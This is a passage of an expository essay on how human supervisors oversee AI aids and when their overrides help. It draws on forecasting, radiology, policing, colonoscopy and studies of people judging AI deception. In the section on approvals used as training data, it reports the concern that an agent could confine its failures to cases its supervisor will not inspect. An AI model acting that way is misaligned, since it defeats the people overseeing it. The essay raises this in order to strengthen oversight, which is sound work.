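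Stern had a computer average the forecasters' official forecast with an automated one, instead of having the forecasters edit the automated one. Over a year he collected 2,555 forecasts for Melbourne, from one to seven days ahead. The official forecasts explained 33.4 percent of the variation in the weather, and the averaged ones explained 41.3 percent.

An earlier 100-day trial also makes it possible to measure the reverse, what the forecasters added to the computer. The automated system alone explained 43.2 percent of the variation, the forecasters alone explained 42.3 percent, and a combination Stern calculated afterwards explained 50.2 percent. The forecasters evidently knew something that was not reflected in the system's forecasts. They also had computer guidance when they made their own forecasts, so they probably used such guidance less well than a plain average could.

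### Hurricane forecasters and DeepMind

In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center used AI models in its live forecasting for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. Older models solve equations for the motion of the air, but this one learned from records of past weather, so forecasters are even less able to follow how it reaches an answer. The center issues an official forecast of each storm's position and wind speed every six hours. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared these forecasts with the average of DeepMind's model runs on the same occasions. The table gives the average errors for 2025, with the official forecast first in each pair.

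| Average error, official / DeepMind | 24 hours ahead | 72 hours ahead | 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, position (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, position (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic, wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

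DeepMind's error in predicting the positions of Atlantic storms three days ahead was 18 percent smaller than the forecasters', though Cangialosi and colleagues describe its lead in the Atlantic as slight. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 27 percent smaller at four days. The comparison covers only the kinds of guidance that reach forecasters before their deadline, although forecasts from some AI models were sometimes late. At most ranges, the forecasters would probably have placed storms more accurately on average if they had issued DeepMind's forecast unchanged.

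They had little reason to do that at the time. It was their first season with the model, and official Atlantic forecasts have usually been more accurate than even the best older single models. A supervisor can't know how much to defer to a new aid until it has a track record, and by then there may be a newer one.

The forecasters did better on wind speed. In the Atlantic they roughly matched DeepMind's model and beat the center's automatic blends of several models from 36 hours onward. In the eastern Pacific they beat DeepMind's model at every range, but some of the blends did about as well as the forecasters. So they finished at or near the top in both oceans, even though the best aid differed by ocean and they could not have known in advance which it would be.

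They also beat DeepMind at 12 hours, when their average error in the Atlantic was 6.1 knots against DeepMind's 7.1. This may be because they can use the latest observations, including those from aircraft flying into the storm, while much of their computer guidance comes from a run that started at least six hours earlier. Fresh observations would give them independent grounds for a forecast, though an engineer could feed the same observations to a faster model.

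Hurricanes sometimes strengthen very quickly, which is among the hardest things for forecasters to predict. For storms that did so between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than the models did, and also did better on a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses. DeepMind's model was in use for only part of the 2025 season, so these results are little evidence of whether forecasters would outperform it too.

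All the 2025 figures come from a fairly small sample. The Atlantic position comparison includes 103 forecasts at three days and 59 at five, many for the same few storms. It leaves out the start of the season, when DeepMind's model was not yet available. The center scores its forecasts after a season ends, against storm tracks it reconstructs, so official figures for 2026 are still to come.

### A hundred experiments

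Hurricane forecasters are experts with decades of institutional practice, whereas laboratory experiments often give ordinary people short tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small gap but one unlikely to be due to chance.

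The average combines gains in some experiments with losses in others. Where people did better than the AI on their own, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did better on its own, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment of the first kind, which involved classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In one of the second kind, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

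The people in the hotel experiment gained 14 points from the AI, and across all the experiments, people with an AI did considerably better than people without one. A hospital that tests an aid only by comparing assisted doctors with unassisted ones can therefore report success without noticing that the assisted doctors do worse than the aid alone.

The split fits the arithmetic of overriding a better aid, but it comes from comparing different experiments, not from varying the AI's accuracy within one. The bird task and the review task differ in many ways besides whether people or the AI did better. The AI systems are also long out of date, and many participants were new to the aid. (Other researchers have since re-analyzed the experiments by the feedback participants received.) The experiments are reasonable evidence that people without help don't pick the right occasions to disagree with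 an aid, but weaker evidence that they never could.

### Two mistakes radiologists make

An experiment with 180 professional radiologists gives a better idea of what goes wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had them read chest X-rays and estimate the probability of various diseases. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than most of the radiologists. But the radiologists sometimes had the clinical history too, so this looks like a favorable setting for combining the two.

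The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not on average. High-confidence predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, while low-confidence ones reduced it.

The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reasoner who combines the same evidence correctly. They found that two mistakes by the radiologists could explain the difference. The first was giving the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. The second was treating that prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same image.

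Suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. An AI relying on the same shadow also gives odds of 3 to 1. If the two judgements were independent, the radiologist could correctly multiply the odds to get 9 to 1. But if the AI has only picked up what the radiologist noticed, the odds should stay near 3 to 1. A radiologist who multiplies them anyway becomes much too confident, and may be most confident when both have misread the shadow.

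The two mistakes don't simply cancel out. When the radiologist and the AI agree, double-counting can make the radiologist overconfident. When they disagree, underweighting keeps the radiologist too close to their own view, even though the AI, if it is the better of the two, will usually be right. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address the underweighting but could worsen the double-counting. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist with the AI's help.

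That solution weakens oversight. Radiologists can't catch the AI's errors in cases they don't see, and the AI handles those cases without the patient history that only a radiologist would have read. Someone also has to decide which cases go to the AI.

### When people judge the behavior of AI

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues published a much larger test, using tasks close to overseeing AI itself. They assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some are about whether a household robot should refuse an order, whether an AI's message is deceptive, or whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously while it works. Others cover facts, reasoning or cultural knowledge. The study used answers from 416 people recruited online. Three of them answered each question without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. The AI answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash,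 neither a leading model by then.

The human committees were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and Sonnet on 65.3 percent. Only the committee was right on 12.7 percent, the correctable share in the previous section, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent, the spoilable share. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78 percent. The committees were less accurate overall than either Sonnet or Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, because the two models tended to fail on the same questions.

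Some of the human advantages were large. In one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 dangerous orders that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people would have accepted. In a set of reports by simulated stock traders, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest messages deceptive that people had judged correctly, and people wrongly flagged only two that Sonnet had judged correctly. (Sonnet did catch four deceptive messages that people missed.)

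These numbers make supervisors look more useful than they would be with more accurate aids, because the researchers chose tasks on which AI still made many mistakes. Near-perfect AI performance was their most common reason for rejecting a dataset. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time, even a perfect supervisor can correct at most 5 percent of its answers.

The researchers then gave other raters one of two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each but without showing its confidence in them. In the second, Gemini broke the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also edit what Gemini had written. Overall accuracy was 61.7 percent with Sonnet's list and 64.5 percent with Gemini's breakdown, both close to the 62.5 percent for raters without help.

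But the committees were now right on different questions. Without help, they had correctly answered 36.7 percent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's list, they correctly answered only 20.6 percent of them. With Gemini's breakdown, their accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On the questions that the models got right, the committees' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's list and 11.5 points with Gemini's breakdown. An institution that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed that its supervisors were correcting about two-fifths fewer of the aid's errors.

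Seeing the right answer did not help the raters much. When Sonnet's top answer to a question about deception was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time.

In one of the deception questions, a user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders fitted the user's demographic group. The assistant picked "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user asked for a definite answer about their gender, the assistant replied that it had no information. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's list included one argument that the assistant had been deceptive and another that it had told the truth. Two of the three raters who saw the list chose the wrong answer.

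Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of its breakdown to people, but on the cultural questions it filled in 96 percent of the parts itself, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

The comparisons between raters with and without help are observational. Shi and colleagues ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. But such a difference should raise or lower accuracy on all the questions. Instead, accuracy fell where the model was wrong and rose where it was right, as it would if people were following the model. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the effect, but much less confident about its size.

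Even answers from unaided people help only if someone knows when to use them. Shi and colleagues tried several rules for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. One used the more confident party's answer, another used the human's whenever the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, and a third estimated from both parties' confidence how likely each was to be right. They tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better party alone. Some combinations did gain, such as Sonnet paired with unaided raters, which added about one point out of a possible twelve on the full test set.

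Part of the trouble is that an AI can be consistently wrong. The researchers measured Sonnet's confidence in one way by asking it each question five times and checking how often its answers agreed. On dangerous household orders, people got 39 questions right that Sonnet got wrong all five times, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. A supervisor who saw only the cases the AI was unsure about would never have seen these. The raters were ordinary online workers, and trained supervisors might have answered more accurately, but training would not have brought those 39 cases to their attention.

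### What people can still see for themselves

In the radiology experiment, the doctors had independent grounds for judgment because the AI could not see the patient's history. Newer systems can ask for it. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study published in Science in October 2026. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and the physicians, who had reference materials, 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

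If the physician's and the system's errors were independent, the physician alone would be right in about 6 percent of the hard cases, and the system alone in about 53 percent. In the emergency cases, which are everyday cases that might suit a generalist, the shares would be about 9 and 42 percent, so the system alone would still be right more than four times as often as the physician alone.

A simulated case gives the physician and the AI the same access to the patient, which makes the comparison fair but removes some information a physician would normally have. The physician can't notice that the patient looks much sicker than an hour ago, or that a relative is answering all the questions. We can't learn from the study how often such observations would change a diagnosis.

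AI still makes visual mistakes that people find obvious. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers repeated the questions, varied them slightly and counted only consistent success, those five averaged 86 percent. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

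Human supervisors are well placed to catch errors like these. Someone who can see what is in a picture can tell that the aid has misread it, even if they are less accurate than the aid in general and can't follow its reasoning. The supervisor can safely step in because the aid is obviously wrong. But if an aid misreads a scan, only an expert could tell, and the expert may misread scans more often than the aid does.

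The exam also doesn't measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary work, because its questions were based on known failures. To catch these mistakes, a supervisor would have to examine every picture carefully, including the great majority that the aid read correctly.

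## Why operators disagree with a reliable aid less and less

Operators tend to override a reliable aid less as they get used to it. They may have learned that it deserves their trust, or they may have stopped checking carefully after it read thousands of images correctly. They may also have run out of time to check, or come to fear being blamed for a wrong override. All four causes produce the same rise in recorded agreement, but each needs a different response, so an institution has to find out which causes apply.

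### How rarely an operator sees the aid fail

Suppose an operator handles 4,000 cases a year, or about 18 each working day. If the aid errs in 1 percent of cases, the operator meets 40 errors a year, nearly one a week. If it errs in 0.1 percent, the operator meets 4, or one every 11 working weeks. Some errors will look plausible enough to pass. If the operator recognizes half of all errors, they will notice 20 a year with the first aid and 2 with the second. At that rate, about one in seven operators using the better aid would go a whole year without noticing a mistake.

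Operators therefore learn an aid's error rate slowly from experience. An operator must see about 300 correct outputs in a row to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000, or nine months of work, to be equally confident that it is below 0.1 percent. Even this pace assumes *outcome feedback*, which means being told the right answer after a decision.

Without outcome feedback, operators can count only the errors they notice, and how many they notice depends on how thoroughly they check. An operator who carefully checks one case in ten from an aid with a 1 percent error rate will find about 4 errors a year, the same number they would find by checking every case from an aid with a 0.1 percent error rate. They can easily conclude that the aid is ten times better than it is and needs only light checking.

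### Learning that the aid is usually right

An operator who can verify that the aid gets case after case right justifiably learns to demand stronger evidence before stepping in. The ideal supervisor in the earlier signal detection example would override an aid that is 95 percent accurate in about 20 of every 1,000 cases, and one that is 99 percent accurate in about one. The more accurate aid makes a fifth as many errors but is overridden about an eighteenth as often, so a steep drop in overrides isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness.

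The decline in disagreement needs no remedy while the aid performs as well as it did before, and it tends to reverse when operators see the aid fail. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) cites studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people rely on it too little afterwards.

The aid may get worse without anyone noticing, perhaps after a software update. Suppose its error rate rises tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. An operator who recognizes half the errors should notice one or two in the next month, but has nearly a one-in-five chance of noticing none.

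### Checking less after a long success

Psychologists call it *complacency* when people check a reliable machine less carefully. The classic demonstration is *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the first of two experiments, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants and alternated between a high and a low share every ten minutes for others.

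After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system caught 33 percent of the failures it missed, while those with the changeable system caught 82 percent. In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very well with either system.

So people stopped checking an aid with a steady record only when they also had other tasks to do. Shifting attention to the tasks that seem to need it is fairly sensible, so telling operators to concentrate harder is a weak remedy. Removing competing tasks should work better, as should letting operators see the aid fail occasionally. But even at its best, the 1993 system missed about one malfunction in eight, so the experiments are a poor guide to how often operators would catch the errors of an aid that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

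Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and, less clearly, reduced workload. It also left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when a system went from helping people analyze information to helping them choose an action, as any aid that recommends a decision does. However, the analysis compares degrees of automation and doesn't follow operators as they get used to one system.

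Few studies so far have examined how people's behavior changes over repeated use of an aid. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 did. Tracking change over time matters because some people defer to an aid from the start. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. This result shows automation bias, but it isn't evidence that people disagree with an aid less after months of use.

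Two recent works look at change over time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared interfaces that recommend an answer with interfaces that don't. Only the participants who saw recommendations changed how much evidence they required before deciding, although their performance stayed the same. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Spatola summarizes his own experiments, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When those systems later made errors, people were worse at detecting even obvious ones.

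Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that could measure this in real workplaces. Some people always have the aid, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered, randomly chosen times. On any given day, researchers can compare people who have used the aid for months with people who have just received it. Any difference in their results is due to habit, because both groups have the same aid and a similar mix of cases.

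### Too many cases and too little time

Overloaded operators tend to do whatever takes the least effort, and with most aids that means agreeing, so a heavier workload leads to fewer overrides. An operator with a queue of cases may doubt the aid's answer but have no time to check it, so the answer stands. Hospital drug alerts show the opposite effect, because dismissing an alert takes one click while acting on it means changing a prescription. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) reports that clinicians override between 46 and 96 percent of these alerts, and cites research that traces alert fatigue to workload and repeated exposure.

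People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, are repeatedly asked for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the "approval fatigue" that follows, when users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, could be an example. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises with experience. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt more often when something seems unusual, so some of them have probably replaced a tedious kind of checking with a better one.

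Fewer cases per person, or more time for each, should bring overrides back quickly, provided the operator hasn't lost the skill to judge them.

The pace of targeting became a public issue in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

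A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared them evenly around the clock, each team would have had about 29 minutes per target, and planners may have vetted many of them before the war. The pace therefore makes hasty review plausible but doesn't prove it. The reported causes also point to different failures. If reviewers checked a target against the same outdated records that the system used, they had no independent grounds to object, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to find a newer source. If someone gave a warning that others ignored, that person did have grounds to object, and the failure was in how others responded.

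### Who gets blamed

An operator may also accept an aid's answer despite believing it is wrong. EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Snellman's forecasters faced this kind of pressure from their superiors.

Suppose a wrong override brings an operator *k* times as much trouble as a wrong acceptance. An operator who wants to stay out of trouble will override only if the chance that the aid is wrong exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). If *k* is 1, that threshold is 50 percent. If *k* is 4, it is 80 percent, so an operator who is 75 percent sure the aid is wrong will still accept its output. A high threshold can be right when wrong overrides do more harm to the public than wrong acceptances, but here it only protects the operator.

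More training can't fix this, because the operator has already spotted the error. The institution has to change what it punishes, for example by judging an override on the evidence available at the time and by investigating cases where the operator accepted bad advice as closely as bad overrides.

### What 95 percent agreement means

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers a few dozen questions, and a formula rates the risk of further violence on a five-level scale. The level determines the woman's protection, from occasional phone calls to a permanent guard. VioGén uses conventional statistics, but the psychologist in charge of it declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula (*In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, 2020), so officers can't trace how it reached a rating.

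At the end, the program asks whether the officer agrees. An officer who disagrees can assign another level and give reasons. Officers agree about 95 percent of the time, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the system. The figure dates from 2014, but officials were still giving it to the New York Times ten years later.

Two hypothetical police stations each have 1,000 cases, and the tool gets 50 ratings wrong at each. Officers at both stations override 50 ratings, so both agree with the tool 95 percent of the time. At the first station, 40 of the overridden ratings were wrong and 10 were right, which leaves 20 mistakes. At the second, officers override ratings at random, so they correct only two or three mistakes, make the other overridden ratings wrong, and end up with about 95 mistakes.

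High agreement is also easy to reach when most cases get similar ratings. In October 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén because only 1 percent of active cases were rated high or extreme risk, according to López Quiroga (2026) in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*. An officer who assumed without looking that nobody was at high risk would match the tool on that point 99 percent of the time. Some agreement may also be compulsory, since a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues reports that officers using a later version could raise the risk level but not lower it.

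The Times investigation in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) provides some evidence about the tool itself. About 8 percent of women with a negligible rating and 14 percent with a low one reported further harm. Among 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, 55 had one of those two ratings. The same two ratings covered 83 percent of active cases in 2024, so women with these ratings were probably killed at a lower rate than women rated higher, and the ratings have some predictive value. The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner. None of these figures separates the ratings that officers changed from those they accepted.

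Individual cases don't show why officers accept a rating, either. Lobna Hemid received a low rating in January 2022, and the police accepted it. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbors had heard her screams, and staff at her children's school said they had seen signs of trouble, but they told the Times that the police had not interviewed them. The officer therefore lacked evidence against the low rating that a longer investigation might have supplied. The officer may have trusted the score or had too little time to investigate further. In some places, one officer is assigned more than 100 women, and a higher rating obliges the police to provide protection they may not have the staff for.

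The experts whom the Times interviewed differ on blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on such tools, thinks the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility for assessing the situation. Ujué Agudo, who studies AI's influence on decisions, says that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame the human monitor when it fails. If Agudo is right, officers also risk blame when they accept an assessment that proves wrong, so fear of blame explains less of their agreement with the algorithm.

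To tell earned trust from the other causes, the police would need to know what officers thought as well as what they entered, because each cause should produce a different pattern of thoughts and entries.

| Cause of high agreement | What further data should show |
|---|---|
| Justified learning | Most overrides are right, and officers still catch blatant errors |
| Weaker checking | Officers consult less evidence and miss blatant errors even on quiet days |
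| Workload | Overrides fall on busy days and recover on quiet ones |
| Fear of blame | Officers who have seen the rating disagree with it anonymously but accept it on the record |

The most useful step would be to have a second assessor who hasn't seen the score review a random sample of cases, including those where the officer accepted it. Outcomes alone are a poor guide because the rating affects them. If an officer raises a rating and no attack follows, either the protection worked or the woman was never in much danger. Agudo suggests that people state their own decision before they see the AI's, which would at least record how often the officer disagreed.

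Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how long reviewers take, whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether they catch seeded errors (known mistakes placed among an aid's outputs). They also suggest treating a falling rate of disagreement as a possible warning, though it can be one only if the aid's accuracy hasn't improved. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job.

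Spain has mostly worked on the tool. VioGén 2, announced in January 2025, abolished the "no risk" level and requires officers to enter more information, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026) reports that the ministry is now preparing another protocol after analyzing dozens of killings and attempted killings. Better questions may well produce better ratings, but they won't show whether officers check the ratings they accept.

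### When approvals become training data

Developers may also use supervisors' decisions to train the next version of an AI system. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes training clinical AI on doctors' overrides. But the supervisor in the earlier example was right only 11 percent of the time when overriding an aid that was 99 percent accurate, so a system that treated all those overrides as corrections would mostly learn mistakes.

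Mitchell and colleagues are more worried about approvals. An alert supervisor might examine an agent's plan and refuse it, while a tired one approves it because the explanation reads well. If developers count approvals from both as successes, training can favor confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These weaken checking further, so the override rate falls again even though the agent's work has not improved.

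An aid with a 1 percent error rate makes 40 errors in 4,000 cases. A supervisor who catches 60 percent of them approves the other 16. If the supervisor checks less carefully and catches only 10 percent, 36 errors are approved and enter the training data as good work. These tend to be the errors people find hardest to see, so training on them may make such errors more common. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict which cases its supervisor won't inspect could confine its failures to those cases.

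They call the loop "potential" and do not measure it in any deployed system. Each step is plausible, but its strength depends on how much developers rely on raw approvals. As a safeguard, they propose auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people are checking before using the approvals for training.

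## How supervisors lose skill or never gain it

An operator who seldom overrides an aid gets less practice at the work the aid has taken over. After some years of this, giving the operator more time per case and protection from blame may not restore good overrides, because the operator can no longer tell when the aid is wrong.

A supervisor can lack the necessary competence in different ways. *Deskilling* is losing an ability through lack of use. Someone who has always worked with the aid may never have acquired the ability. And a skilled person may not know what is happening in the present case, because the aid has been handling it. Suppose three pilots' moving maps fail. The first learned to navigate by radio beacons but has forgotten how. The second trained entirely on moving maps. The third navigates well but has been thinking about something else for half an hour and doesn't know where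 the airplane is. The first pilot needs practice, the second needs a course, and the third needs only a few minutes to catch up but may not get them in an emergency.

### Which skills fade first

Bainbridge expected operators' physical skills to decay, starting with fine timing. Research on pilots suggests that well-learned physical skills last longer than she feared and that thinking skills decline first. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental calculations and recognizing abnormal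 situations.

Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Casner and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. All 16 had previously received considerable training in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacons. Eleven still flew without the autopilot at least sometimes to stay in practice, but none practised navigating by beacons alone.

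The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During arrivals without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, by an average of 732 feet. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they missed an assigned altitude on 5 of 32 occasions, by an average of 4,686 feet. Imprecise flying could explain an error of 700 feet, but an error of more than 4,000 feet probably means the pilot forgot the instruction or lost track of where it applied.

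An experimenter also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without either aid. How much pilots' minds wandered under automation was correlated with how well they did on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation among 16 people, and pilots who navigate poorly may also find navigation harder to follow. The study also didn't test the pilots before they relied on automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

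If the pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for supervision. Supervisors need to keep track of a situation and recognize when something is wrong, and those abilities seem to fade soonest.

### Poland and Japan

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In Poland, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found that this rate fell sharply when doctors who had been using AI worked without it, but Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such drop in Japan.

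| | Poland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 4 centers | 1 center |
| Doctors | 19, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies | All but beginners |
| Period | 3 months before AI arrived and 3 months after | 3 years |
| Procedures | 795 before and 648 after, all without AI | 2,356 with AI, matched with 2,356 without |
| Use of AI | On some days and off on others | In half the rooms |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent | No decline, and strong detectors improved |

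"Strong" detectors in the Japanese study were those who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. Weaker detectors neither improved nor declined when they worked without AI.

The mix of patients in the Polish study may have changed when the centers introduced AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. Even after adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower once the centers had introduced AI. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centers had recorded, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third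 of the patients.

The study gives another reason for this doubt. With AI switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, less than they had found without AI a few months earlier. According to a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raises detection by about 8 points, which would have brought the earlier rate to about 36 percent. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive even with AI on, or this AI helped less than usual. Or perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the 6-point drop was unrelated to skill.

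Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that trials have overstated the benefit of AI. A trial at these centers after AI was introduced would have shown a gain, from 22.4 percent without AI to 25.3 percent with it, although both figures were below the 28.4 percent recorded before AI was introduced.

The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4, which could be chance. The centers with the highest initial rates fell furthest. The best detectors may have had the most skill to lose, or their high initial rates may have been partly luck. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before, so the additional growths they missed were probably smaller ones.

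Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), doubts that the doctors in the Polish study, who averaged more than 27 years' experience, could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may have changed their habits, or may have been tired or rushed because of the extra patients. Knowing how long they spent looking would help, but the study doesn't report this, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and focus on other parts of the job. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating".

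Three years is long enough for deskilling to appear, but also for doctors to improve for ordinary reasons, which could hide it. If a doctor gained two points with AI but would have gained five without it, the study would show an improvement. Neither study followed a comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

The matching in the Japanese study may not have made the two groups of patients alike. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found invasive cancer about twice as often in the rooms without AI. They suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) answers that the numbers were small and that cancers averaging 2 centimeters across are hard to miss, so the patients in the two groups probably differed in unmeasured ways. That is a reasonable defense of the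 AI, but it weakens the study's other comparisons. An otherwise favorable editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

Doctors in both countries kept doing about half their colonoscopies without AI, so alternating between aided and unaided work can't easily explain why the results differ. But it may have limited skill loss in both groups, so neither study is a good guide to what happens to doctors who use AI for every patient.

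### A third study, in Norway

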